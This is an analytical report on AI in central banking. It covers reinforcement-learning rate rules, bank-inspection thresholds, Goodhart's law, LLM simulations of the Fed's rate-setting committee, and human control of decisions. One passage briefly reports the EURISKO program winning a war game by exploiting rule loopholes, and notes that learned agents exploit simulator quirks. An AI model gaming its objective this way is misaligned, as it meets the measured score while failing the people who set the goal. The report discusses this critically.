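In reinforcement learning, software learns by acting and receiving a score, called a reward, for the result. Hinterlang and Tänzer first built a simulated economy from US data for 1987 to 2007. Its two equations calculate inflation and the output gap from recent values of both and from past interest rates. They made a linear version and a neural network version. The neural network's average squared error on the historical data was 25 per cent smaller than the linear version's.

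The software then acted as the central bank. In each simulated quarter it received the latest inflation and output figures and set an interest rate of zero or more. The economy then advanced one quarter, and the software received the negative of the loss as its reward. One neural network, the critic, learned to estimate the long-run reward from setting a given rate in a given situation. Another, the actor, chose the rate, and training shifted its choices towards those with higher estimated rewards. Each training run had 500 episodes of up to 50 quarters. A loss counted 1 per cent less for each quarter it lay in the future, so a loss ten years away counted for about two-thirds as much as an immediate one.

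To help training, Hinterlang and Tänzer added a penalty of ten times the squared deviation whenever inflation or output was more than two points off target. They left this penalty out of the reported results, so they trained the software on a harsher objective than the one they judged it by.

They compared the learned rules with the Fed's actual record and with formulas that economists already use. The best known is the Taylor rule:

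interest rate = 1 + 1.5 × inflation + 0.5 × output gap

The balanced-approach rule, which the Fed includes in its reports to Congress, is the same except that it multiplies the output gap by 1. The table shows the average loss when each rule replaced the Fed's decisions in the simulation.

| Rule | Linear economy | Neural network economy |
|---|---|---|
| Actual Fed policy | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Taylor rule | 1.96 | 7.36 |
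| Balanced-approach rule | 2.21 | 1.29 |
| Best learned linear rule | 1.80 | 1.18 |
| Best learned nonlinear rule | (not tried) | 1.04 |

In the neural network economy, both learned linear rules cut the loss by over 35 per cent compared with actual policy, and both nonlinear rules cut it by over 43 per cent. In the linear economy, the improvement was only 2 to 6 per cent.

Most of the large improvement didn't require machine learning. The balanced-approach rule, which anyone can calculate by hand, cut the loss by 32 per cent in the neural network economy, and the best learned linear rule is almost identical to it. With inflation at 3 per cent and output 2 per cent too low, the balanced-approach rule gives an interest rate of 3.5 per cent, compared with 3.35 per cent for the learned rule and 4.5 per cent for the Taylor rule.

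The Taylor rule's very poor result is a reason to doubt the simulated economy. In the neural network version, a higher interest rate raises inflation when output is below its sustainable level. A central bank that follows the Taylor rule in a slump therefore raises the rate to fight inflation, gets more inflation, and raises the rate again. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this effect of interest rates comes from the 1990s, when US output recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers became cheaper. A coincidence in 20 years of data thus became cause and effect in the simulation.

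Software trained in such a world can learn to exploit its quirks. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) describes a 1980s program called EURISKO, which beat its human opponents in a naval war game by sinking its own slowest ships so that the rest of the fleet could manoeuvre. Its creator concluded that it had found loopholes in the rules, not real principles of fleet design.

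Other experiments show gains in the same range. In *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy*, Flak (2025) finds that a learned rule reduced expected loss by 10 to 50 per cent compared with standard Taylor rules, depending on the set-up. It also matched the Fed's past decisions better than the original Taylor rule, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.77. But the learned rule kept output slightly below its sustainable level, perhaps as insurance against outbreaks of inflation. A squared loss penalises a small permanent shortfall very little, since a gap of 0.3 points adds only 0.09 before weighting, but a legislature that asked for maximum employment might object strongly to such a shortfall.

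Wang and colleagues found that the simplest method did best. They fitted a linear economy to US data from 1955 to 2025 and let the software raise the rate by half a point, lower it by half a point or leave it alone. Their table of results lists nine approaches, of which six learn and three follow fixed rules. The winner, Q-learning, keeps a table with a score for each action in each of 1,512 situations. After every step it adjusts one score:

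new score = old score + 0.1 × (reward + 0.99 × best score in the next situation − old score)

If the old score is −600, the reward is −10 and the best score available next is −580, the new score is −598.4. After many such steps, good actions have higher scores than bad ones.

Q-learning's average return, the discounted sum of its rewards, was −615, compared with −681 for a neural network method, −683 for the Taylor rule and −715 for never changing the rate. Returns varied much more than this between simulated episodes, with a standard deviation of 310 for Q-learning and 438 for the neural network. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the top two negligible in size. Two of the six learning methods did worse than never changing the rate. Even under Q-learning, inflation typically missed the target by almost three percentage points, so the experiment gives more reason to be cautious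 about complicated methods than to be enthusiastic about simple ones.

Language models can learn in simulators too. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, connect a small language model to six economic models so that it learns from the simulated results of its actions instead of from how sensible its text sounds. They point out that doing nothing can look like the safest policy. Suppose inflation is 3 per cent and w is 1. Leaving the rate alone keeps inflation at 3 per cent for two years, with a loss of 1.00 each year. Raising the rate creates an unemployment gap of half a point in both years but lowers inflation to 2.2 per cent in the second. The losses are then 1.25 and 0.29, so waiting is better over a one-year horizon but worse over two years. Their reward also penalises each action according to its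 size, which makes waiting even more attractive. Dubey and colleagues treat the horizon, the penalties and the tolerance around each target as settings to vary and test, and they keep the economic loss separate from the training reward so that a bad outcome remains visible even when the reward is high.

### Why the real economy may react differently

All these rules were learned in economies whose equations stayed fixed. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that such equations can change when policy changes, because people take the policy into account. This is known as the Lucas critique.

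The classic case is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Suppose that for 20 years people have expected 2 per cent inflation, and unemployment has been half a point lower for each extra point of inflation, because firms whose prices rose faster than wages hired more workers. A model fitted to data from those years would predict that raising inflation to 4 per cent lowers unemployment by one point. If the central bank acts on this, workers soon expect 4 per cent inflation and ask for higher wages. Unemployment returns to where it was, and inflation stays at 4 per cent. The model described the past correctly but wrongly predicted the effect of a policy that nobody had tried.

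Hinterlang and Tänzer reply that the critique matters little in their case because the Fed was already in effect targeting inflation throughout their sample, and the learned rules change only how it does so. This is convincing for the linear rule that resembles the balanced approach, but less so for the nonlinear rules, one of which would have cut the interest rate to zero in 2002 and 2003.

They also tested the linear rules in 11 other economic models, in most of which households and firms look ahead and adjust to the new rule. The linear rule that had done best in the neural network economy did 11 per cent worse than the Taylor rule, measured by how much inflation and output varied. A learned rule that also used the previous quarter's figures did 19 per cent better than the Taylor rule. It had come second in the first test, so it would have been hard to identify as the more robust rule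 from that test alone. The 11 models couldn't run the nonlinear rules, so the largest reported gain, which came from a nonlinear rule, couldn't be checked in them.

Another solution is to let the simulated public learn as well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes studies in which only the policymaker learns from those in which citizens do too. In a tax experiment by Zheng and colleagues, described in the survey, one program set tax rates while simulated people learned how to work and trade. The high earners learned to shift income between periods to pay less tax, which a fixed equation would not have predicted. But training becomes unstable when both sides keep changing, so the researchers had to introduce taxes gradually.

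Results depend on how the simulated people learn. Chen, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Monetary Model*, trained a simulated household that started with no knowledge of the economy. It learned to reach a stable outcome under every combination of monetary and fiscal policy they tried, including some under which an older model of learning does not settle. The same central bank policy can therefore look workable or unworkable depending on an assumption about how households learn, which is hard to check.

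More data will help only partly. Danielsson and Uthemann argue that a model can learn how people react to a policy change if its training data contain similar changes, and countries have tried many policies. But the critique applies in full to a policy without precedent.

### When should a supervisor flag a bank?

A supervisor also needs an objective, and for inspections it can be very simple. Let p be the probability that a bank is in trouble, C1 the cost of a needless inspection and C2 the cost of a missed failure. Inspecting the bank has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, because the inspection is wasted if the bank is sound. Not inspecting it has an expected cost of p × C2. The supervisor should inspect when the second is larger, which means when

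p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a missed failure costs 20 times as much as a needless inspection, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent.

| A missed failure costs | Inspect when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|
| The same as a needless inspection | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 10% |
| 20 times as much | 4.8% |
| 100 times as much | 1.0% |

Much standard software uses a threshold of 50 per cent by default. A supervisor who kept that setting would be treating a missed bank failure as no worse than a wasted inspection.

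The formula assumes that an inspection prevents the whole cost of a failure. If it prevents only half, the threshold in the example rises from 4.8 to 9.1 per cent. The model's probabilities also have to be right on average. If only 2 per cent of the banks that a model scores at 5 per cent get into trouble, the supervisor will inspect too many of them.

Supervisors' choice of which banks to inspect implies how much worse they consider a missed failure than a needless inspection, even if they never discuss it. Suppose an authority has enough staff for 100 inspections and inspects the 100 banks with the highest risk scores. If the last of these has an 8 per cent probability of trouble, the authority is acting as if a missed failure were 11.5 times as bad as a needless inspection. If a budget cut reduced the number of inspections to 50, this ratio would fall, even though nobody had decided that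 failures were less serious.

### Who may set the ratio?

Neither the Fed's nor the ECB's governing law contains such a ratio. Staff can estimate parts of it, such as the hours an inspection takes or what past failures cost deposit insurers. But the bank and the supervisor pay for a needless inspection, while depositors, taxpayers, borrowers and other banks may pay for a failure. Deciding how much expense to impose on one group to protect another is a policy judgement that better data won't settle.

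The strongest candidates to set the threshold are the bodies that already answer for supervision, namely the Federal Reserve Board in the United States and the ECB's Supervisory Board and Governing Council in the euro area. Analysts could show these bodies how many inspections and missed bank failures to expect at several thresholds, and the bodies could choose one and record why. Otherwise an analyst could change how many banks face an inspection by editing one line of code. These bodies would need reliable error rates to choose well, but Danielsson and Uthemann note that financial authorities are often reluctant to measure and report the accuracy of their own figures consistently.

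The weight w raises the same problem in monetary policy, where it is harder to solve. Members of a rate-setting committee can agree on a decision while disagreeing about how much unemployment matters. If they had to vote on w first, they might never reach a decision on the interest rate.

### Does AI suit routine supervision but not crises?

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI suits routine supervision but is dangerous in systemic crises, when many institutions are in trouble at once. They judge each task by six criteria: how much data there is, whether the rules change, whether the objectives are clear, who has authority to decide, whether anyone can assign responsibility, and how bad a mistake would be. The table gives their ratings on four of these.

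| Task | Data | Do the rules change? | Objectives | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, compliance, consumer protection | Ample | Hardly | Clear | Small |
| Routine bank supervision and forecasting | Ample | Hardly | Mostly clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a small bank | Limited | Partly | Clear | Moderate |
| Failure of a large bank, severe market turmoil | Rare | Fully | Complex | Severe |
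| Global systemic crisis | Very rare or none | Fully | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

They first point out that systemic crises are rare, occurring in a typical OECD country in one year out of 43. Each crisis also differs from the last, because authorities guard against whatever went wrong before. In 2008 the problem was risky mortgages inside complicated securities, and supervisors did not learn which data they needed until the crisis had started.

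They add that objectives change during a crisis. The goal "prevent the failure of important banks" doesn't settle who should bear the losses or which laws may be relaxed. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, Switzerland made emergency changes to its rules. Politicians take charge at such moments because only they have the legitimacy to shift large sums from one group to another. A model that kept optimising the pre-crisis objective would be solving the wrong problem.

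The argument about scarce data is strong but slightly overstated, because modellers can pool countries. At a rate of one crisis per country every 43 years, the 38 OECD members would have about 38 crises in that time. But many of these would be part of the same event in 2008, so there would be far fewer independent cases. Evidence on how forecasting models perform in unfamiliar conditions is mixed. The New York Fed's nowcast went badly wrong in spring 2020, but a flexible model outperformed a linear one most clearly during crises, so a model can be less reliable in a crisis than in normal times and still be better than the alternatives.

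A model should be compared with people, who have no more past crises to learn from than it does. Danielsson and Uthemann concede that crises surprise human supervisors too, but reply that people can borrow ideas from other fields, as Sweden did in 1992 when it separated bad loans from the healthy parts of its banks. That example may be unrepresentative, because people remember the improvisations that succeeded. Danielsson and Uthemann's view that AI only matches patterns also dates from 2024, and current models are much better at working through unfamiliar problems. These points weaken the argument from creativity but do not affect the argument from objectives, because even a very capable model would still need someone with authority to decide who takes the losses.

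AI is best suited to tasks where the authority can soon find out whether the model was right, and only some of routine supervision is like that. Supervisors have ample data for checking whether a bank filed a report or followed a rule, but not for predicting which bank will fail, since so few do. The objective is not fully clear either, because the cost ratio is missing. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves point out that a model used for every bank can make the same error everywhere, whereas a human examiner who misreads a file makes only one.

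Danielsson and Uthemann's later work seems partly at odds with their earlier warning. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges* (2025), they expect private AI to shorten bank runs from days to hours or minutes, too fast for officials to respond. They suggest emergency lending that starts automatically when market indicators reach a preset level. This is compatible with their earlier warning, because people would choose the trigger, the collateral and the limits in calm times. But they also expect central banks to need AI that chooses its own interventions, which would mean relying on a model in the conditions where Danielsson and Uthemann trust it least. Whether officials should keep such decisions is a separate question from whether anyone can specify the objective in advance.

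### How banks adapt to a known score

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for control purposes. This observation, known as Goodhart's law, resembles the Lucas critique but concerns the measure itself. Once a bank knows which figures determine its score, it can change them without changing the risk.

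In the invented early warning model based on bad loans and spare capital, a bank with 10 per cent bad loans and one point of spare capital has a 43 per cent probability of trouble, far above the 4.8 per cent threshold. To get below the threshold honestly without reducing its bad loans, the bank would need about ten points of spare capital, which is very expensive. It could instead lend struggling customers the money to make their payments, so that most of the bad loans look healthy. If it then reports 3 per cent bad loans, its score falls to 4.3 per cent and the model no longer flags it, even though the bank is at least as risky as before.

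If many banks do this, some that report few bad loans will fail. The next time modellers train the model, reported bad loans will predict failure less well than they did before supervisors began to rely on them, and the model will give them less weight.

AI could make this kind of adaptation easier. Danielsson and Uthemann give the example of the leverage ratio, which limits how much a bank can borrow relative to its capital. A bank could use AI to search for derivatives that have the same economic effect as borrowing but count differently under the rule. In his lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Danielsson adds that AI could adjust a portfolio to pass a stress test, a simulated crisis that supervisors use to check a bank's strength, without changing the underlying risk. Both practices can be legal. They also complicate the claim that AI suits routine supervision, because the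 clear and stable rules that help a supervisor's model are equally useful to a bank's model searching for ways around them. Danielsson bases this argument on incentives and past behaviour and does not measure how often it happens.

Supervisors can make a score harder to manipulate by using data that the bank doesn't control, such as what other banks report about the same borrower. They can also keep the exact formula secret, but that makes it harder for a bank to contest a decision. A workable compromise might be to publish the objective and the kinds of data in the model, and to tell a flagged bank the specific reasons it was flagged, while keeping the weights confidential.

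Random inspections also help, because no bank can avoid them by improving its score, but the penalties must be large. If a bank gains 10 million by disguising its bad loans and has a 5 per cent chance of an inspection that would uncover this, the penalty has to exceed 200 million to make the disguise unprofitable on average.

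## Could language models help set interest rates?

Language models can predict most of the Fed's interest rate decisions one meeting ahead. They explain the committee's reasons less reliably, and there is no evidence yet that they would choose better rates than people do.

Some people support letting language models help set interest rates. *The Bots Are Coming for the Federal Reserve* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes the author Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote in the New York Times in November 2026 that "the time for an algorithmic Fed has come". Fed chair Kevin Warsh expects AI to play a more modest role, changing monetary policy by improving forecasts, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Chair Warsh says AI will fundamentally change how monetary policy is made* (2026). A trade newsletter, Blockworks' *SimFOMC*, argues that a model able to predict what people will do could also do their job. This argument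 conflates three claims that each need their own evidence: that a model can predict a committee's decisions, that it can explain them, and that it would decide well.

### How the simulated committee works

In the most developed simulation, *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026), twelve copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, play the twelve voting members of the FOMC. Each copy receives a persona based on one real member's biography, policy record and recent speeches. Another step classifies the speeches as hawkish (inclined to raise rates to fight inflation), dovish (inclined to cut them to support jobs) or dependent on the data, and gives the newest speeches the most weight. The persona for Warsh describes an inflation hawk who nevertheless sees a case for cuts because AI is raising productivity.

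The members then receive economic data, the last policy statement and summaries of the news and the Beige Book. Because the official Beige Book is about two weeks old by the time of a meeting, the program updates it through web searches for each Fed district. These updates can introduce errors. An excerpt from the updated Dallas report for July 2025 opens with tax figures from March and includes a steel plant in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, which is in the Atlanta Fed's district.

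Each member recommends a rate and states how confident it is. The program turns a confidence of c into a margin of uncertainty in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point):

σ = 25 × (1 − c) / c

A member who is 50 per cent confident has a σ of 25, and one who is 85 per cent confident has a σ of 4.4. When a colleague argues for a different rate, the member moves part of the way towards it:

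new view = old view + σ² / (σ² + s²) × (colleague's rate − old view)

Here s measures how unreliable the argument is. If s is 10 and the colleague wants a rate 20 basis points higher, the unsure member moves by 17 basis points and the confident one by 3. In practice the members hardly differ in confidence. In a run for April 2026, all twelve reported an average confidence between 80 and 85 per cent.

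The meeting has a fixed order. The chair describes the main problem without naming a rate. Members assess the economy, junior members first, and then state their preferred rates in a second round. The chair proposes a rate, members signal whether they can accept it, and the chair may revise it before the vote. If fewer than half of the members dissent, the proposal passes. Otherwise the outcome is the median of the members' preferred rates.

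### How well it predicts the Fed

Kazinnik and Sinclair tested the simulation on 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026 and found an average error of 8.3 basis points. The table compares the simulation with a model that uses the same members' opinions but has them vote without debate, with a forecast of no change, and with a Taylor rule. A predicted move of less than 12.5 basis points counts as a hold.

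| Forecast | Average error (basis points) | Within 25 basis points | Correct hike, cut or hold | Average error when the Fed moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 94.5% | 90.8% | 12.8 |
| Same opinions, no debate | 7.5 | 91.7% | 93.1% | 13.6 |
| No change | 12.6 | 88.1% | 66.1% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 29.4% | 28.4% | 35.0 |

The Fed usually moves by 25 basis points or not at all, so always predicting no change would be within 25 basis points 88 per cent of the time. The simulation's 94 per cent is only a modest improvement on that. The direction of the decision is a better test, and there the simulation clearly beats the naive forecast of no change, correctly classifying 39 of 40 hikes, 29 of 34 cuts and 130 of 144 holds.

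Some of those holds were easy to predict, because the Fed kept its rate near zero for 47 meetings in a row between January 2010 and October 2015. The simulation got all 47 right. Excluding those meetings, it classified 88 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with 57 per cent for a forecast of no change. It did worst in 2022 and 2023, when its average error was 22.6 basis points because it repeatedly predicted increases of half a percentage point when the Fed chose three-quarters.

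The simulation also starts every meeting with the real previous rate and statement, so its mistakes never accumulate. In slides for an ECB conference, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026, *FOMC In Silico*) reported a harder test, in which each simulated decision became the starting point for the next meeting. Holm-Hadulla (2026), an ECB economist, called accuracy in this test "much lower" in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*. The errors jumped whenever policy changed course, although for most of the period they were smaller than those of the Taylor rule and the voting model. The July paper reports accuracy only for meetings that start from the real previous rate, which supports using the simulation for the next decision but not for a rate path over the next two years.

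GPT-4o can recall 97 per cent of the past decisions, though its errors were about as small for the 22 meetings held after its training data ended.

### The missing comparison with markets

The prices of futures contracts reflect what investors expect the Fed to do. If the rate is 3.625 per cent and futures imply an average of 3.80 per cent after the meeting, investors see roughly a 70 per cent chance of a quarter-point increase. Just before a meeting, these prices usually favour one outcome clearly, so they are a much harder benchmark to beat than a forecast of no change.

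Kazinnik and Sinclair don't compare the simulation with market pricing over the 218 meetings. The simulation probably also benefits from some market information, because its members see the yield on two-year government bonds, which depends on expected Fed policy, and are instructed to consider market expectations. A fair test would compare the simulation with futures prices from the same day, and then check whether the two together predict better than futures alone.

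A small version of this test is under way. From July 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair planned to record each forecast five to seven days before the meeting, alongside the odds on two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. That leaves only four meetings in 2026, too few to show which of two good forecasters is better.

The forecasts recorded earlier did poorly. In April 2026 the simulation pointed to a cut that month and an increase in June, and the Fed did neither. A corrected version got both meetings right, but only in hindsight. For July, it produced a rate of 3.81 per cent from that month's data, which counts as an increase from 3.625, but the Fed did not raise rates until September. This fits the backtest, where many of the wrongly classified holds came one meeting before or after a real change.

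### Smaller simulations

Other simulations reach similar or much lower accuracy, mostly because their tests differ. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses three types of member instead of twelve individuals. One agent reads market odds from futures, another drafts three policy options, and the three members debate them and vote. The best version predicted 15 of the 16 decisions in 2023 and 2024, or 93.75 per cent. With so few meetings, its true success rate could be anywhere from 70 to almost 100 per cent, and its advantage over the basic version comes from one meeting. Because the system is given the market odds, the result also can't show that it has information the market lacks. The paper also reports that the system predicted every decision in 2018, compared with 75 per cent for an earlier simulation, *MiniFed* (2024).

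Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) set a harder task in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*. Seven agents, ranging from strongly hawkish to strongly dovish, predict the decision when the Beige Book comes out, two weeks before the meeting. They see one another's answers and can revise their own. The 60 test meetings exclude any decision that matched the one before or after it, which removes long series of holds or increases. The system's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.48. Debate improved on single models, but a score this low suggests that predictions become much less reliable once the easy meetings are removed.

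In *A Persona-based Rate Action Index*, Helm and Dassori (2026) built personas for 17 of the Fed's 19 policymakers from 24,333 passages of their public statements. Software could tell which persona had written an answer 48 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent by chance. The personas also roughly matched the members' reputations as hawks or doves, but a simple average of each member's past statements matched them about as well.

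| System | Meetings tested | Result | Most common outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazinnik and Sinclair | 218, 2000 to 2026 | 91% correct | 66% |
| Hou and colleagues | 16, 2023 to 2024 | 94% correct | 56% |
| Takano and colleagues | 60 selected as difficult | F1 of 0.48 | 50% |
| Helm and Dassori | 2022 to 2025 | 69% correct | 47% |

The last column shows how often a forecaster would be right by always naming the most common outcome.

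### The political pressure experiment

If a simulation captures how the committee reaches decisions, researchers can use it to study situations that history doesn't provide. The 2025 version of *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair) simulates what happens when a president publicly attacks the Fed chair for keeping rates too high. It uses economic conditions from late July 2025, when the target range was 4.25 to 4.50 per cent.

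| | Average rate, normal conditions | Average rate, under pressure | Meetings with dissent, normal conditions | Meetings with dissent, under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With debate | 4.42% | 4.38% | 0% | 88% |
| Without debate | 4.38% | 4.39% | 0% | 61% |

Kazinnik and Sinclair concluded that the Fed "is only partially insulated from politics", but much of this result followed from rules they had set. They reduced the weight of the chair's proposal from 30 to 10 per cent and set the proposal 10 basis points below the committee's median. They also lowered the preferred rate of a likely successor to the chair and made it easier for likely successors to dissent.

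All the dissents in the debates came from the simulated Christopher Waller, who was considered the most likely successor. Normally, a member could dissent only if their preferred rate was more than 25 basis points from the final rate, but for likely successors the minimum fell to 15. Even without pressure, the simulated Waller's preferred rate was 22 basis points below the final rate, so he would have met the lower minimum without changing his mind. The experiment shows what would happen if ambition affected votes this way, but provides no evidence that it does.

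The real committee met on 29 and 30 July, and both Waller and Michelle Bowman voted for a cut, but the simulated Bowman never dissented. The simulation's news summary included articles up to 31 July, so it could have contained reports of the real decision.

The July 2026 version replaced this design with one in which the president demands a rate one percentage point below the current one. In some runs only the chair's proposal moves towards the demand, and in others every member also hears about it. When pressure reached only the chair, eight to eleven of the other eleven members dissented, the proposal failed, and the final rate hardly changed. A public demand lowered the rate by about 10 basis points more than private pressure did. A public demand for a higher rate had a similar effect in the other direction.

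This experiment is better because the voting rules no longer specify how members respond. Kazinnik and Sinclair suggest that a public demand gives members a common point to coordinate on. But a language model may also move towards any number in its instructions, whoever it comes from. Kazinnik and Sinclair could check this by telling members about an equally extreme rate from an irrelevant source, such as an old textbook exercise. If the committee moved just as far, the result would reflect GPT-4o's behaviour rather than the Fed's.

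### What the ECB discussant criticised

Holm-Hadulla's main objection was that the model treats a policy decision as a single number. Committees also decide what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds. With one number, the median view can win a majority against any alternative, which is why the voting model uses it. With several choices at once, there may be no such winner. Suppose three members rank three options:

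| Member | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Raise now | Hold and promise a rise | Hold and promise nothing |
| B | Hold and promise a rise | Hold and promise nothing | Raise now |
| C | Hold and promise nothing | Raise now | Hold and promise a rise |

Members A and C prefer raising rates now to promising a rise, A and B prefer promising a rise to promising nothing, and B and C prefer promising nothing to raising rates now. Every option loses to another, so the result depends on the order of the votes, and the chair has far more influence than in a model that reduces each member's view to a single rate. The July version still makes that simplification, so its finding that the chair has little power may not carry over to real meetings.

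He also pointed out that all members receive the same information, whereas real officials read different sources and talk to different people. Kazinnik and Sinclair give members their own speeches and district conditions, but in the July version everyone still receives the same economic data.

One of the strengths he listed has since disappeared. In March, the simulated committee's average error was 29 per cent smaller than that of the voting model, which has no debate. By July, the voting model was slightly more accurate. Kazinnik and Sinclair now say that debate mainly helps members agree. When they removed the first discussion round or the chair's opening, dissent rose by about 40 per cent but accuracy hardly changed. Most of the forecasting ability therefore comes from the members' initial opinions, so an accurate forecast is no evidence that the simulated debate resembles a real one.

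### Does who sits on the committee matter most?

Kazinnik and Sinclair's July paper claims that appointments matter far more than the chair or the mandate. They simulated an economy with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, then replaced four of the committee's twelve members with well-known hawks or doves. After four meetings, the interest rate was 1.68 percentage points higher with the hawks than with the doves. Replacing Jerome Powell with Warsh as chair changed it by about 0.02 points.

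These figures aren't directly comparable, because each meeting in the first experiment built on the previous one, so differences accumulated, while every meeting in the second started from the same point. At the first meeting, the preferred rates of the replacement hawks and doves differed by 0.37 points. That is still a large gap, but we would expect personas built from hawks' records to favor higher rates.

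Results also changed when the researchers changed the program. In tables apparently left over from an earlier version, the September effect of a renewed oil shock under Warsh is about 40 basis points, compared with 12 in the final version. The simulated Warsh sided with the doves in the earlier version and with the centre in the final one. A central bank using the program would therefore have drawn different conclusions about its new chair depending on the version.

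Individual members can also differ from a model's portrayal of them. The simulation placed Lisa Cook among the doves in April 2026, but in October she was one of the two members who wanted an increase. This shows how quickly a label such as "dove" can become a poor guide, though it doesn't prove that the persona was wrong, because inflation by then was higher than the April run had assumed.

### Would a simulated committee choose well?

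The backtest can't show whether language models would help set interest rates, because it counts any difference from the Fed's decision as an error. In January 2022, US consumer prices had risen by about 7 per cent in a year, yet the Fed left its rate near zero. The simulation predicted 0.42 per cent, about 30 basis points higher, and this counted among its largest errors. Many economists now think the Fed raised rates too late, but a model that copied the Fed's decisions perfectly, including the delay, would have scored better.

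The simulation also depends on the committee it predicts, because it uses the members' speeches, the last statement and the last rate. If it replaced the committee, it would soon have no new human judgement to imitate and would increasingly respond to its own past decisions. Accuracy fell sharply in the test closest to this situation, in which simulated decisions fed into later meetings.

Researchers could test a simulated committee in model economies, as they have done with learned interest rate rules, though they would again have to choose a loss function first. One finding suggests the present simulation might do badly. When Kazinnik and Sinclair told it to pursue only low inflation during the surge of 2021 and 2022, it raised the rate by just 6 basis points on average. They attribute this partly to the Fed's habit of moving gradually. Such caution may be realistic in a forecast of the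 Fed, but a system meant to carry out a legal mandate should respond more strongly when the mandate changes.

### Agents in other central bank tasks

It is easier to test whether an AI agent chooses well when the costs of its choices can be measured, as in the bank payments task that Aldasoro and Desai gave to AI agents. Suppose a bank has 10 million available and owes 1 million that can wait an hour, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it will have to make an urgent payment of 10 million before then. If the bank pays the 1 million now, it may have to borrow 1 million later at a cost of 1,000, so the expected cost of paying now is 500. If waiting costs 100, the bank should wait, and anyone can check whether the agent chose to.

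Central bank economists are also trying out language models to analyze policy. *Assessing Monetary Policy Globally* (Vilán, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, combines them with economic models to assess policy in different countries. Kazinnik and Sinclair presented their simulation at the ECB and the Bank of England, but no central bank appears to have announced that it uses a simulated committee to prepare its decisions. The Reuters journalist Leika Kihara wrote in 2025 that few may be ready to let AI agents set policy. Kazinnik and Sinclair present the agents as tools for studying the policy process, "not as replacements for policymakers".

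Staff could still use such a simulation before a meeting, for example to find objections to a draft statement or to see which new figures would change members' minds. To test its value, they could write down the objections they expect before running it, then check after the meeting whether their list or the simulation's was closer to what members said. The personas currently rely on public information, and a central bank could improve them by adding confidential forecasts and memos. The output would then be an informed prediction of the bank's next decision, which traders would pay a great deal to see, so the bank would have to guard it as closely as the confidential documents.

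## Which decisions should people keep, and does their review work?

The Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England all say that people make their important decisions and that AI only assists. Only some of the reasons for this would hold however accurate AI became. Keeping the final vote also gives people less control than it seems to. In experiments, doctors and consultants often accepted wrong advice from AI. An AI-written summary or set of scenarios can also influence a committee whose members cast every vote themselves.

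### Where central banks draw the line

In June 2024 the BIS told central banks to embrace AI but not to let it replace humans in setting interest rates, according to Reuters' *Central banks must prepare for profound impact of AI, BIS says* (2024). About a week later Piero Cipollone, a member of the ECB's Executive Board, said in *Artificial intelligence: a central bank's view* (2024) that humans need to remain "firmly in control", citing trustworthy use, accountability and the public's trust in the central bank. He also worried that Governing Council members, who compare different readings of the economy, could slip into groupthink if they all relied on the same AI.

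The fullest ECB statement on human judgement in supervision comes from Pedro Machado, a member of its Supervisory Board. In *Artificial intelligence and supervision*, Machado (2025) said that human judgement must be at the heart of any material output that affects a bank, "and not merely 'in the loop'". For example, Heimdall prepares the files on proposed board members, but supervisors assess the candidates. Machado added that supervision has no well-defined target function for a machine to optimise.

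The Fed takes the strictest line on monetary policy. Cook (2026) said in *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* that the FOMC "is not using AI in developing or setting policy". A speech published in July 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025) contains the same statement and lists writing, coding and research as tasks in which AI helps staff. In *Operationalizing AI at the Federal Reserve*, Governor Christopher Waller (2026) said that Reserve Bank staff use an internal AI tool to summarise background material for meetings other than the FOMC's. Analysts also use AI to find themes in notes of interviews with businesses and community leaders. Waller said of the staff who summarise documents this way that "the human makes the decisions".

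The Bank of England's written policy leaves more room for automation. *The Bank's artificial intelligence (AI) strategy* (2025) distinguishes decision augmentation, in which AI recommends options, from decision automation, which involves no human. It allows automation "where appropriate" for specific tasks but does not name them. The Bank also speaks more freely about AI and interest rates. Its chief economist, Huw Pill, said that the Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) uses AI to understand the economy better, according to Moneyfacts' *Huw Pill warns economy is getting tougher to predict* (2026).

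Pill and Cook may be describing similar practices. ECB staff have used a random forest to help prepare monetary policy since 2022. The model doesn't set the rate, but whether it helps to "develop" policy depends on when development begins. The same question applies to the Fed's interview notes, because Reserve Bank presidents rely on local contacts to know how their districts are doing. If AI picks out the themes in the notes and a president repeats them at an FOMC meeting, AI has had some part in policy, even though no one used it at the meeting.

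### Which reasons would survive better models?

Central banks deal with rare shocks, and reserve managers told OMFIF that AI tools often misinterpret unusual scenarios. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how this could become dangerous. An AI system does simple tasks well, so people trust it with harder ones until it reaches one it can't do, by which time it may be advising on a crisis.

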